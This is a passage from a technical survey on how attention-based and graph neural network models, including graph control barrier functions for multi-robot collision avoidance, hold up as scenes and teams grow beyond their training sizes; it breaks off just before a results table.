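*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies all scores by s·log n, where n is the number of items and s is a number that the network learns. Nakanishi chose log n after letting a language model learn a separate multiplier for each input length, because the learned values closely followed a logarithm. With this change, if the top score exceeds the second highest by more than 1/s, the top item's weight approaches 1 as n grows. For example, with s = 0.43 and an advantage of 5, the weight is 0.96 among 16 items and above 0.999 among 1,024. In Nakanishi's tests, language models with this change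 could find a key piece of information in texts about ten times as long as those in training. But if all the scores lie within 1/s of one another, the top item's weight still shrinks towards zero, so the network can still miss a hazard that it scores only slightly above its surroundings.

Setting the temperature to zero removes dispersion completely, because the network then reads only the item with the highest score. But when Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, did this to softmax networks already trained on the same priority task, they were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items.

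The remaining errors came from the learned scores. Within each class, the score rose with priority, as it should, but each class also had its own small offset. Across 20 networks, these offsets ranged from 0.19% to 0.60% of the priority range. If priorities are spread evenly, the top two of 16 items differ by about 6% of the range on average, so the offsets rarely matter and training doesn't remove them. With 4,096 items, the gap shrinks to about 0.02%, and the network often picks an item because of its class's offset. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy with 4,096 items to within half a percentage point.

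Mohsenvand's networks did up to 18.5 points worse than the published ones at some sizes, so the 36.3% is not directly comparable with the 22.6% in the table. The best published method gets 62.7% at this size.

Mohsenvand's own solution compares priorities within the network, which counts how many others outrank each item and selects the item with a count of zero. After training on at most 16 items, this network was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, in all ten training runs. A version trained with a soft count fell to 42% at 4,096 items. With the temperature set to zero, which makes the count exact, the same weights were right on at least 99.96% of sets, so the network had learned the correct comparisons and the soft count caused the errors.

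Poor resolution matters for safety under some rules but not others. If the cup rule needs only the smallest distance, confusing two devices at 5.00 and 5.01 cm is harmless. If the required distance depends on the type of device, picking the wrong one of two close candidates can cause a violation. Dispersion is dangerous under both versions of the rule.

The result also depends on which objects share the attention. Some learned barrier functions, which certify the safety of robot teams, attend only to neighbours within a fixed radius. The number of objects sharing attention then depends on how many robots are within that radius, not on the size of the whole team. Veličković and colleagues note that such local attention can still fail when a neighbourhood holds more items than any did in training.

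### When outputs settle as scenes grow

Some networks provably give stable results as their inputs grow. In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) show what this requires. They first choose which small and large inputs count as equivalent. For example, a scene can be equivalent to one with k copies of every object (duplication), or to one with added objects whose features are all zero (zero-padding).

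The network must then be compatible, meaning that equivalent scenes produce the same output, and continuous, meaning that scenes close to each other produce similar outputs even if they differ in size. If both conditions hold and a sequence of growing scenes approaches a limit, the outputs approach a limit too. Under a stronger form of continuity, the outputs for two scenes of sizes n and m differ by at most a constant times R(n) + R(m), where R(n) bounds the distance between a scene of size n and the limit.

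The mean is compatible with duplication because copying every object leaves the average unchanged. The sum is incompatible with duplication but compatible with zero-padding if an all-zero object contributes nothing. The maximum is also compatible with duplication, but whether it is continuous in the stronger sense depends on how one measures the distance between scenes.

Whether the theory covers the rule "raise an alarm if any object is hazardous" depends on how the distance between scenes is defined. Suppose distance is the average change per object. If one object in a scene of n harmless objects becomes hazardous, the distance between the original scene and the new one is proportional to 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The correct answer still changes from safe to unsafe, so the rule is not continuous and the theory gives no guarantee.

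If the distance is instead the largest change in any one object, the two scenes stay equally far apart however many objects they contain. The rule is then continuous, and a network that uses the maximum can meet both conditions. But the guarantee now has a stricter requirement, because a large scene counts as close to a small one only if every object has a close counterpart. A single unfamiliar hazard violates this requirement, even if all the other objects are familiar.

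A network can also satisfy the theory through zero-padding, by summing the hazard signals and capping the result at 1, provided that every harmless object contributes exactly zero. The residual signal of 0.01 per object in the earlier example violates this condition.

Levin and colleagues also trained networks on small sets and tested them on larger ones. The network that took a maximum generalised best when finding the largest distance from the origin among points on a circle, while the network that took a mean generalised best when estimating a statistic of the whole population. The cup rule resembles the circle task, since the smallest distance to a device can be found by taking the maximum of the negated distances.

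A network that answers "safe" to every input is stable, but it is wrong whenever the input is unsafe. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) therefore separates three properties: whether a network accepts inputs of different sizes, whether its outputs remain stable as the size changes, and whether its error at new sizes falls as the number of training examples grows. It studies how fast the error can fall when all the training examples have one size and the learned rule must work at every larger size.

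The theory describes a rule as a weighted combination of patterns, such as the average of a feature or an interaction among a few objects. It assumes that the true rule has the same weights for any number of objects. Its other main assumption is about how quickly patterns contribute less as they become more complex.

If the contribution of patterns declines as a power of their complexity, the error at a fixed size falls as a power of the number of training examples, m, but the error across sizes falls only as a power of log m. In a simple case with one feature per object, the error across sizes is proportional to 1/(log m)², so cutting it to a quarter requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million. If the contribution declines exponentially and fast enough, the error across sizes falls almost as fast as 1/m. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no learning method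 can improve on these rates for all rules of the given kind.

The hazard rule generally violates the first assumption, that a rule's average squared value stays the same when the number of objects changes. The rule outputs 1 if a scene contains a hazard and 0 otherwise, so its average squared value is the share of scenes with a hazard. If each object has an independent 1% chance of being hazardous, that share is 15% for scenes of 16 objects and 63% for scenes of 100. The assumption can hold only if hazards become rarer per object in larger scenes. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average error over scenes, which can be small while the network is wrong in almost every scene of a rare and dangerous kind.

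### Rules that a standard GNN cannot express

Some rules are out of reach however much data there is. Suppose a storage robot must never put three mutually incompatible substances in one cabinet:

*For all x, y and z: not all three of the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z) are incompatible.*

Suppose the rule is that no three substances in a cabinet may be mutually incompatible. Two cabinets hold six substances each, and every substance is incompatible with exactly two others in its cabinet. If an edge joins each incompatible pair, the edges in the first cabinet form two separate triangles, so the rule is broken twice. In the second cabinet they form a hexagon, so no three substances are mutually incompatible and the rule holds.

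If a standard GNN runs on both graphs with the same starting features for every node, each node receives two identical messages in the first round, so all twelve nodes compute the same new state. The same happens in every later round. Each graph therefore ends with six nodes in the same state, and every aggregator returns the same result for both graphs, so the network must either allow both cabinets or forbid both.

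The network can't tell the two cabinets' graphs apart, even with more training or a different aggregator. Both cabinets hold the same number of substances, so a test that varied only the number of objects could miss the problem. Giving each node a unique label would let the network distinguish the graphs, but its answer could then depend on how the substances were numbered.

This limit can be stated exactly in logic. A standard GNN can distinguish two graphs only if some sentence of two-variable counting logic is true of one and false of the other. Sentences in this logic can use "and", "or", "not" and phrases such as "there are at least three x", but only two variables, which can be reused. "Every substance is incompatible with exactly two others" can be written this way, but the cabinet rule needs x, y and z at the same time.

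In *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024), Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues looked for such blind spots in 18 standard planning domains. They turned each state into a graph and searched for pairs of structurally different states that no standard GNN could tell apart. They found none in 11 of the domains. In Blocks, they found a goal state and a non-goal state with this problem. One graph was two separate rings of six nodes and the other was a single ring of twelve, the same pattern as the two cabinets on a larger scale.

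These pairs were rare. One version of Blocks had 54 among about 110,000 structurally different states, and GNNs trained on Blocks usually generalise well. But a safety rule can depend on a distinction that the network cannot make, and a high average score would not reveal this. Drexler and colleagues also tested a weaker form of message passing that ignores how many identical messages a node receives, as taking a maximum does. With this form, the network could not distinguish some states in two further domains.

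One of the two main remedies is to compute the missing fact outside the network and supply it as an input. For example, Drexler and colleagues marked each part of the goal as achieved or not, which removed all the blind spots in Ferry, a domain about transporting cars. For the storage robot, other software could mark every substance that belongs to an incompatible trio.

Alternatively, a network can keep a state for every pair of objects. Mohsenvand's network updates the state of a pair (a, b) by checking each other object k against both a and b. If a and b are incompatible, and some k is incompatible with both, the rule is broken. This happens in the triangles but not in the hexagon. In tests by Drexler and colleagues, the corresponding three-variable logic distinguished all structurally different states in all 18 domains. Tracking pairs takes more computation. With 100 substances, there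 are 10,000 ordered pairs and about a million checks per round.

Levin and colleagues saw this limit in practice when they trained networks to compute a weighted density of triangles in a graph. A standard GNN met their conditions for stable outputs but performed poorly because it could not express this function.

Larger scenes may also contain longer chains of connected objects. For example, a rule might forbid liquid on any surface that is connected to a power source through any number of metal parts. Each round of message passing carries information one step further, so long chains need more rounds, and small errors can build up. Mohsenvand tested this on a map of 250 towns. For each town, the network had to name the town just before it on the shortest route from a starting point. The farthest town was 63 roads away, while routes in the training maps had at most 15. Networks that passed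 real numbers from round to round were right for 58, 27 and 137 towns in three training runs. Networks that rebuilt their state in each round from yes-or-no results were right for all 250 in every run, although they used a fixed rule to add up the route lengths.

### Small recognition errors add up

Even a perfect aggregator depends on what it receives. The earlier example of missed devices follows a general formula. If a system misses each hazard with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of k hazards is

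1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a system has a 1% chance of missing each hazard, and the misses are independent, its chance of missing at least one is 9.6% with 10 hazards and 63% with 100. To keep the overall chance at 1% with 100 hazards, the system can miss each one only about 0.01% of the time. A detector that scores well on individual objects can therefore be inadequate for a rule about all objects in a large scene.

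The same formula applies to false alarms. If the network wrongly flags each harmless object 1% of the time and takes the maximum, 63% of scenes with 100 harmless objects will set off an alarm. Both false alarms and misses become more common as the number of objects grows. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so only better recognition can solve both problems.

Errors are rarely independent. Glare from a window may hide all the devices on one side of a bench at once. Correlated errors like this make it less likely that a scene contains a miss, but when one occurs, the system misses many hazards together. A second look helps only if it avoids the cause of the error, for example by using a camera at a different angle. Some misses don't lead to a violation, such as overlooking a laptop at the far end of the room. For the cup rule, k is roughly the number of devices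 the cup passes closely, so a few devices along its route can be riskier than many spread across the building.

### What robot experiments with more objects measured

The cube and switch experiments by Zhou and colleagues are an early comparison of these architectures in robot control. One policy combined the objects with a simple sum. Two others, based on attention and on graph convolution (a simple form of message passing), exchanged information between the objects before the sum. A plain network received all the objects as one long list, with zeros in the unused places.

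With reinforcement learning, the plain network did not learn to push three cubes. It learned to flip three switches and did fairly well with fewer, but it failed completely with more. The other policies mostly kept working with up to six objects, and the simple sum usually matched or beat the more complex designs. A larger version of the simple sum did better with the three cubes it was trained on but worse with five or six, so training scores did not predict which version would transfer best.

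When Zhou and colleagues let the cubes collide, success rates fell by about 15%, and attention often did better than the simple sum. Collisions make the relations between cubes matter, and a policy that adds up separate descriptions of each cube has to recover those relations after adding them.

Attention did much worse in a related experiment. In *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated three-fingered robot to move one chosen cube to a target while two other cubes lay in the way. The attention policy failed completely when they added more than two cubes to this scene, and it also got worse when they removed cubes. Their linear relation network computes one relation between each object and the goal, adds up the relations and rescales the result to a standard range. Its success rate held up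 with many more cubes, even when it had trained with only one cube in the way.

Dispersion is unlikely to explain the failure of attention here, because with a score advantage of 5, the chosen cube would still have 95% of the weight among nine objects. Mambelli and colleagues suggest that the attention policy had overfitted to scenes with exactly two other cubes. Together, the two studies show that the same type of aggregator can transfer well in one task and badly in another, even with few objects.

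When Mambelli and colleagues replaced the rescaling step with a simple average, the policy still learned the task with three cubes, but it succeeded less often as they added more. They attribute this to a change in the spread of the merged values that the later layers had not been trained on. Rescaling has two drawbacks for safety rules, though. It removes the overall size of the sum, which may be what distinguishes three cups on the tray from two. It can also dilute the signal from a single hazard, as a mean does, unless the harmless objects contribute almost nothing.

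Like Zhou and colleagues, Mambelli and colleagues measured task success rather than constraint violations. They rewarded the robot for moving the chosen cube and did not penalise it for hitting the others, so a policy could score just as well in a crowded scene by shoving the other cubes aside.

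## Graph barrier functions: one safety certificate for any number of agents

Researchers who study teams of mobile robots measure collisions directly, and they have also proved a safety theorem for teams of any size. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on simulated teams of 8 robots, or agents, and used it without retraining on teams of up to 1,024. Each agent runs its own copy of the network and reacts only to what is nearby. The theorem extends the control barrier function, a standard tool of control theory.

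### A limit on how fast a robot may approach danger

A control barrier function (CBF) gives every state x of a system a number h(x). The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up a region that contains no unsafe state. In every state, at least one available action must satisfy

dh/dt + α · h(x) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces α · h with any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) While h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall. If a system starts with h ≥ 0 and always obeys the inequality, h never becomes negative.

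Suppose a robot can change its speed instantly, h is its distance from a wall minus 10 cm, and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 50 cm per second when h is 50 cm, but at no more than 5 cm per second when h is 5 cm.

Distance alone is not a valid barrier function for most robots, because they need time to brake. A robot that drives at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs at least 50 cm to stop. If it is driving towards a wall 30 cm away, a collision is certain, so a valid h must already be negative even though the distance is still positive. The same is true of the cup that moves towards a monitor too fast for the arm to stop it in time.

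A valid h can serve as the test in a safety filter like the one Brunke and colleagues used on their robot arm. Here the proposed actions come from a nominal controller, which steers toward the goal and ignores collisions. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for many robots, finding the closest action that satisfies the inequality is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

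### From the whole team to one neighbourhood

A barrier function for a whole team takes the state of every agent as input, so a function for 8 agents can't process 9. Engineers can instead write one barrier function for each pair of agents, but 8 agents form 28 pairs and 1,024 agents form 523,776. Some agents may also have no action that satisfies the constraints from all their pairs at once.

Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, measured the drawbacks of the pairwise approach. When a central computer chose all the agents' actions together, no agent collided, but each decision for 128 agents took 0.244 seconds, about eight times the length of a simulation step. When each agent solved its own problem and assumed that its neighbours would take no evasive action, the computation was fast enough, but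 the share of agents that avoided all collisions fell from 94.5% in teams of 16 to 55% in teams of 128.

Two years earlier, *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave each agent a learned barrier function that depends on its own state and those of the neighbours it observes. The network combines the neighbours' inputs by taking a maximum, so the number of neighbours can vary. If every agent's function satisfies the barrier conditions, the minimum of these functions is a barrier function for the whole team, so local conditions are enough to keep the team safe.

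Qin and colleagues trained with 8 simulated drones and tested with up to 1,024, enlarging the area to keep the density similar. With 1,024 drones in a maze, each drone was safe in 99.56% of time steps on average, or 97.41% without an extra procedure that corrects actions during use. Neither figure shows how many drones collided, because an unsafe share of 0.44% could mean that four or five drones were in collision throughout or that all 1,024 collided briefly.

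The 2023 work replaced the maximum with attention and marked each neighbour as a controlled agent or an obstacle, because an obstacle won't move out of the way. Its theorem covered only a fixed team size. GCBF+ removed that restriction.

### The definition and the theorem

A graph control barrier function (GCBF) assigns a value to the neighbourhood of one agent. The graph's nodes are the agents and the points where their lidar beams hit obstacles. An agent receives information only from nodes within a sensing radius R.

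Agents have a radius r, so their centres must stay more than 2r apart, which limits how many can fit within distance R of any agent. Zhang and colleagues define M as the largest number of nodes a safe neighbourhood can contain, including the agent itself. The function h always has M input slots, and a constant fills the empty ones. In the experiments R is 0.5 and r is 0.05, so in two dimensions a neighbourhood can hold at most (0.55/0.05)² = 121 agents, even if the team has thousands.

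To be a GCBF, h must have two properties:

- **Inequality:** there is a policy under which dh/dt + α · h ≥ 0 holds for every agent, in every arrangement of the team and for every team size from M upwards.
- **Locality:** nodes at distance R or more have no effect on h. Removing such a node leaves the value of h unchanged, and the gradient of h with respect to the node's state is zero.

The rate dh/dt depends on the neighbours' actions as well as the agent's own, since h can fall when a neighbour approaches an agent that is standing still. The neighbours choose their actions based on their own neighbourhoods, which extend up to 2R from the original agent, so nothing farther away affects the inequality. Adding agents on the far side of a large hall therefore doesn't change the inequality for an agent on the near side.

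The theorem also requires that the team has no collisions whenever every agent's h is non-negative. If a team of any size starts with every agent's h non-negative and its actions always satisfy the inequality, no agent ever collides with another agent or an obstacle.

The difficult part of the proof concerns neighbours that come and go. Suppose an agent's h is 0.2, and the arrival of a new neighbour makes it jump to −0.1. The inequality limits only the rate of change, so it may hold both before and after the jump even though the agent has left the safe region. Locality prevents such jumps because a new neighbour first appears at distance R, where it affects neither h nor its gradient, and its influence grows smoothly as it comes closer.

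M is also large enough that more than M nodes can be within range only if there has already been a collision. With a smaller M, a newcomer might push a nearer agent off the list while the team is still safe, and h could jump. The rest of the proof goes from one change of neighbours to the next. If h is non-negative just after one change, the inequality keeps it non-negative until the next, and it stays non-negative through that change because it is continuous.

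### How eight agents train the network

GCBF+ trains two graph neural networks together, one for h and one for the policy. Both merge the neighbours with softmax attention. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents move under the current policy, and the program records the neighbourhoods they encounter.
2. The program labels a neighbourhood unsafe if it contains a collision, and safe if the agent avoids collisions for the next T steps under the current policy. All others remain unlabelled. For most types of robot T is 32, which is about one second of simulated time.
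3. A barrier loss penalises h for being too low in safe neighbourhoods, for being too high in unsafe ones, and for any violation of the inequality.
4. A quadratic program finds the joint action closest to the nominal controller's that satisfies the inequality under the current h, and the policy learns to imitate it.

The labels in step 2 account for braking. An agent that is clear of a wall but can no longer stop in time does not get a safe label, because it crashes within the next T steps. The 2023 version labelled states by distance alone. The safety rate dropped when Zhang and colleagues cut T to 4.

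The quadratic program in step 4 needs information about the whole team, so it is used only in training. Imitating its actions removes a conflict in the 2023 version, whose policy imitated the nominal controller directly. Because that controller ignores collisions, every evasive move counted as an imitation error. The quadratic program's actions already satisfy the learned inequality, so the policy can in principle reduce both losses to zero.

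### Where the trained network departs from the proof

The theorem assumes a function that already satisfies the inequality in every neighbourhood and at every team size, but training only penalises violations in the neighbourhoods it samples. The theorem therefore does not establish that a network trained on 8 agents is safe with 1,024. With 8 agents in training, no neighbourhood contains more than 7 other agents, so the inequality might not hold in a neighbourhood with 12. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally that the learned networks always keep the team safe.

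Qin and colleagues prove a bound on how often their learned functions violate the conditions on new data. But the bound applies only to data from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover denser scenes either.

Locality also holds only approximately, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. A node that scores 5 points less than the only other node still gets 0.7% of the weight. In the experiments, the learned weights approached zero near the sensing radius without any explicit training signal, so the jumps in h were probably small. A designer could make locality exact by multiplying the exponential of each neighbour's score by a factor that falls smoothly to zero at R, such as (1 − d²/R²)², where d is the neighbour's distance.

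The theorem also assumes that the neighbours respond as the policy expects. In one hand-written scheme that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, each agent in a pair makes half of the correction needed to satisfy the inequality. If one agent runs different software and makes no correction, the other's half may not be enough. A learned policy can depend on its neighbours in the same way, although the division of the correction is not written down anywhere.

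The theorem also treats time as continuous, but real and simulated controllers act in discrete time steps. In the same simulator, a hand-written barrier function with its own safety proof had a safety rate just under 100%, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the time steps are the reason.

GCBF+ had a safety rate above 80% in environments with more than 1,000 agents. If all the theorem's conditions had held, the rate would have been 100%. We can't tell from the collisions which condition failed, and some agents may have started outside the safe region.

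### More agents or more crowding?

Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of simulated robot, from simple points to drones with realistic flight dynamics. They ran each of three separately trained policies from 32 random starts, for 96 runs per setting. The safety rate is the share of agents that never collide during a run, the reaching rate is the share that arrive at their goals, and the success rate is the share that do both.

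Only some tests enlarged the area as the team grew. Dividing the number of agents by the area separates the two changes. The last column of the table assumes that agents are spread evenly and ignores the edges of the area.

| Setting (two dimensions) | Area | Agents | Agents per unit area | Average number of other agents within R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 × 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Test with obstacles | 16 × 16 | 256 | 1 | 0.8 |
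| Test with obstacles | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fixed-area test | 8 × 8 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fixed-area test | 8 × 8 | 1,024 | 16 | 12.6 |

The most impressive result is a success rate above 98% with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles. That test had 128 times as many agents as training but only twice the density, and the obstacles were no more closely spaced than in training. The success rate also exceeded 98% with 256 agents at the same density. In the three-dimensional version, the agents were farther apart than in training, with about 0.6 per unit volume instead of 1. These results are good evidence that GCBF+ can handle a change in the number of agents, but they provide little evidence about how it handles a change in density.

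The fixed-area test increases both count and density. With 1,024 agents in an 8-by-8 area, the average agent has about twelve neighbours, more than any agent could have had in training. Each agent has an average space of 0.25 by 0.25 and must keep its centre at least 0.1 from every other centre. Twelve neighbours are too few for softmax dispersion to matter much, but the combinations of positions and speeds are new to the network.

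In the fixed-area tests, GCBF+ had the best safety rate of the compared methods in the denser scenes, but its reaching rate fell as the density rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its agents get stuck in deadlocks, where they block one another and the nominal controller cannot separate them. InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that penalises collisions, kept a reaching rate near 100% while its safety rate dropped significantly. A high reaching rate is easier to keep in this simulator because agents that collide keep moving and can pass through a traffic jam. For robots with nonlinear dynamics, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of over 55%, so up to 45% of the agents collided or failed to arrive.

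The 2023 version showed a similar loss of progress in a test with one obstacle for every four agents. The safety rate never fell below 99.12%, but with 128 agents and 32 obstacles the success rate was only 84%. At least 15% of the agents therefore stayed safe without reaching their goals.

The 2023 experiments also separated the number of agents from their density more carefully. Zhang and colleagues trained with 16 agents and ran three series of tests. In one, the area stayed the same as the team grew. In another, the area grew with the team to keep the density constant, but success still declined for some robots. Random goals in a larger area are farther away, so each agent meets more others on its way. The last series therefore kept the density constant and also limited each agent's journey to 4 units. Success then stayed at or above 97.1% for a simple car, 99.7% for a car with a realistic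 steering model and 99.5% for a drone, with up to 1,024 cars or 4,096 drones.

With density and journey length held constant, the number of agents had almost no effect, as expected when each agent reacts only to its neighbourhood. Longer journeys are riskier because small chances of collision add up over many encounters, just as small chances of missing a hazard add up over many objects.

All these rates are averages per agent. At a 98% success rate, about 20 of 1,024 agents collide or fail to arrive. A single colliding pair violates a constraint that forbids all collisions in the team, and the same per-agent rate produces more such violations in a larger team.

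Zhang and colleagues also flew small real drones. Six drones swapped positions in 32 trials without a collision, so the true collision rate could still be as high as about 9% per trial (at 95% confidence). The largest flight had eight drones, as many as in training, so the flights test whether the method works outside simulation but not whether it works with more drones than in training.

### Later methods

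GCBF+ needs the robots' equations of motion and a nominal controller that can reach the goal. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO, a method that needs neither. DGPPO learns from simulated experience and is designed for discrete time steps.

DGPPO's barrier function predicts the worst constraint value an agent will encounter if it keeps following the current policy, with positive values meaning danger. As the agent moves, fewer steps remain, so the worst value still to come can't rise. An agent whose predicted worst value is safe therefore remains safe under that policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prediction, if exact, is a valid discrete-time barrier function. When they instead used the current constraint value, which ignores what happens next, the safety rate in one transport task dropped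 by about 15%.

The discrete-time proof compares h at one step with h at the next, so h may jump when a neighbour appears, and the strict locality condition is unnecessary. But the inequality must still hold across the jump, and the network has to learn to satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a valid function of this kind works for any team size, though they acknowledge that satisfying the constraint in all states is hard with learning. In their main experiments, DGPPO had a safety rate close to 100% with three agents and performed similarly with five and seven in one task. These teams are too small to show whether DGPPO would work with hundreds of agents.

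*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) presents SS-MARL, which limits the expected number of collisions per agent instead of using a barrier function. The limit in this case was one per episode. SS-MARL was trained with 3 agents and tested with up to 96, in an area that grew in proportion to the number of agents. More than 90% of the episodes with 96 agents were successful, meaning only that every agent arrived. The average number of collisions per agent stayed below 5, which allows up to 480 per episode for 96 agents. A limit on expected collisions may be acceptable for light contact between slow robots, but not for drones.

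### Agents of different kinds

GCBF+ assumes that all agents have the same equations of motion. A mixed team would violate this assumption even if the network correctly identified every agent's position and speed. Suppose two drones fly towards each other at a combined speed of 1 m/s. If each can brake at 1 m/s², they need 25 cm to stop approaching each other. If one carries a heavy load and can brake at only 0.5 m/s², they need 33 cm. A barrier function trained on unloaded drones would classify a gap of 30 cm as safe, although a collision is already certain.

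Zhang and colleagues propose marking each node with the agent's type, but leave this to future work. The network would then need training on the different types, because a label absent from the training data carries no information about how well an agent brakes.

Some existing tests include agents that do not cooperate. In a task by Qin and colleagues, predators chase prey that are gathering food, and the safety rate counts only the prey. The two roles have different goals but the same equations of motion. In one GCBF+ flight test, a person moved a drone on a tripod unpredictably among the flying drones, which avoided it. This obstacle had the same size and maximum speed as the other drones, so the test changed how a neighbour behaved but not what it could physically do.

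## Crowded scenes: conflicting constraints and agents that stop making progress

The theorem behind graph barrier functions assumes that every agent always has an action that satisfies its inequality. In a crowd, an agent may have no such action, even if it judges every neighbour correctly. Or it may satisfy every constraint by standing still and never reach its goal.

### Two constraints that leave no common action

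A robot that controls its acceleration can't change its speed at once, so its choice of action has no immediate effect on dh/dt. Engineers therefore apply the barrier condition twice, which gives a condition on the second derivative. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, write it as

d²h/dt² + (λ₁ + λ₂) · dh/dt + λ₁λ₂ · h ≥ 0,

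where h is the distance to a neighbour minus the minimum distance, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants.

Suppose a robot is standing on a straight track while one neighbour approaches from the left and another from the right. Each neighbour moves at a steady 1.5 m/s and is 2 m short of the minimum distance. The robot can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in either direction, and both constants are 1 per second. For each neighbour, h is 2 and dh/dt is −1.5, so d²h/dt² must be at least 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1. The robot must therefore accelerate away from each neighbour at 1 m/s² or more:

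| Constraint | Permitted accelerations (positive means to the right) |
|---|---|
| Left neighbour alone | 1 to 2 m/s² |
| Right neighbour alone | −2 to −1 m/s² |
| Both neighbours | None |

Checking one pair at a time would not reveal any problem. If the neighbours approached at 1 m/s instead, the robot could satisfy both constraints by staying where it is. Staying there would also work if both neighbours braked at 1 m/s². They would do so if they ran the same filter, but a person pushing a trolley might not.

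In two dimensions a robot can often move aside, and then its maximum acceleration matters. Yang and He simulated a drone that was flying away from two fixed points at about 20 m/s and had to stay within 500 m of both. After one more step under a standard filter, the drone could still have met either limit alone, with at least 0.15 m/s² to spare, but the best action for both fell short by 0.19 m/s². The drone could meet one limit by braking and accelerating sideways towards that point, but the points lay on opposite sides of its path, so moving towards one made the other limit harder to meet.

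A standard filter detects such a conflict only when no permitted action is left. Yang and He instead compute a margin, the largest amount by which any available action satisfies all constraints at once. Their controller predicts this margin one step ahead for nine candidate commands. Among those that keep the margin large enough, if any, it picks the one that departs least from the task. The new controller completed all 20 simulated missions with four drones near their communication limits. The standard filter ran out of permitted actions in every mission, before any drone had exceeded its range.

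Making a learned barrier more accurate does not solve this problem. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) notes that limited acceleration, geometry or noise can leave the filter without a solution however good the learned part is. One remedy is to design each barrier as if the robot could accelerate less than it really can. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives conditions under which barriers designed this way are compatible, but reports that an optimising controller can still reach points where it finds no solution.

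Another remedy is to let the filter relax a constraint slightly, with a penalty for doing so. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) shows that a higher penalty can't remove the part of this relaxation caused by limited braking, so its method enlarges the safety margin to absorb that part.

### Deadlock

In a deadlock, every agent has a permitted action, but that action keeps it where it is. The simplest case involves two robots that drive straight towards each other, each with its goal behind the other. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse a filter that limits each robot's approach speed to

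γ · (distance² − D²) / (4 · distance),

where D is the minimum distance and γ is a positive constant. If D is 1 m and γ is 1 per second, each robot may approach at 0.38 m/s when they are 2 m apart, but at only 0.05 m/s when they are 1.1 m apart. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the nominal controller's. That controller points straight ahead, so a swerve would only take the action further from it. The robots slow down and stop 1 m apart, although each could have driven around the other.

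Grover and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the robots and their goals lie on one line in this order, even if one robot pursues its goal more aggressively than the other. Deadlocks occur at the boundary of the safe region, and the number of possible deadlocked arrangements grows combinatorially with the number of robots. A small random push can separate the robots, but they may block each other again.

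Learned barriers can also cause deadlocks, which is probably why a smaller share of GCBF+ agents reach their goals in dense scenes. *FORMULA* (2026), which combines learned barriers with a formation planner, describes teams that stall in narrow passages even though the planned motion is physically possible. When a robot is nearly stationary and the safety terms dominate, the method temporarily moves its reference position.

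Rostomyan and colleagues prevent deadlock by deciding in advance which robot should give way. A central computer stores a preference for which robot in each pair should yield, and that robot accelerates less even before a safety constraint takes effect. They derive conditions on the preferences and the nominal controller under which no deadlocked state exists. Their proof covers identical robots that cross a single conflict zone along fixed, straight corridors. Researchers have mostly used learned coordination in open spaces with many possible routes.

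### Learned coordination under a fixed rule

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, combine a learned planner with a safety controller that has no learned parts. In their system, called HMM, a graph neural network gives each agent a nearby waypoint every eight time steps. The safety controller steers towards the waypoint and enforces a hand-written rule for the agent's nearest neighbours and obstacles:

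distance ≥ r + d₀ + v² / (2a).

Here r is a safety radius, d₀ a fixed margin, v the closing speed and a the available braking, so the last term is the distance needed to stop. For two agents, a is twice the braking capacity of one, because both can brake. An engineer wrote this lifted constraint, so HMM tests whether learned coordination, rather than a learned constraint, transfers to larger teams.

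To enforce the rule, the controller gives each constraint an extra variable that tracks how much room is left before the constraint is violated. It then removes any part of the planned action that would make this variable wrong. Doing this with a direct formula instead of a quadratic program made training about 14 times as fast. The states in which all the variables are correct form the "constraint manifold" of the title.

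Guo and colleagues trained HMM with 3 agents, using 3 obstacles in four two-dimensional tasks and 6 in two drone tasks. They then tested it with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size, so both the number and the density of agents rose up to sevenfold. They compared it with DGPPO, which learns a barrier function, and with InforMARL and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which learn from penalties for violations. These three methods became less safe as the number of agents rose, and they often failed. HMM's safety rate stayed near 100%, and its success rate was the highest in most tasks.

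Guo and colleagues also measured what each part of HMM contributes. The table shows the safety rate followed by the success rate, in per cent, for four of the six tasks:

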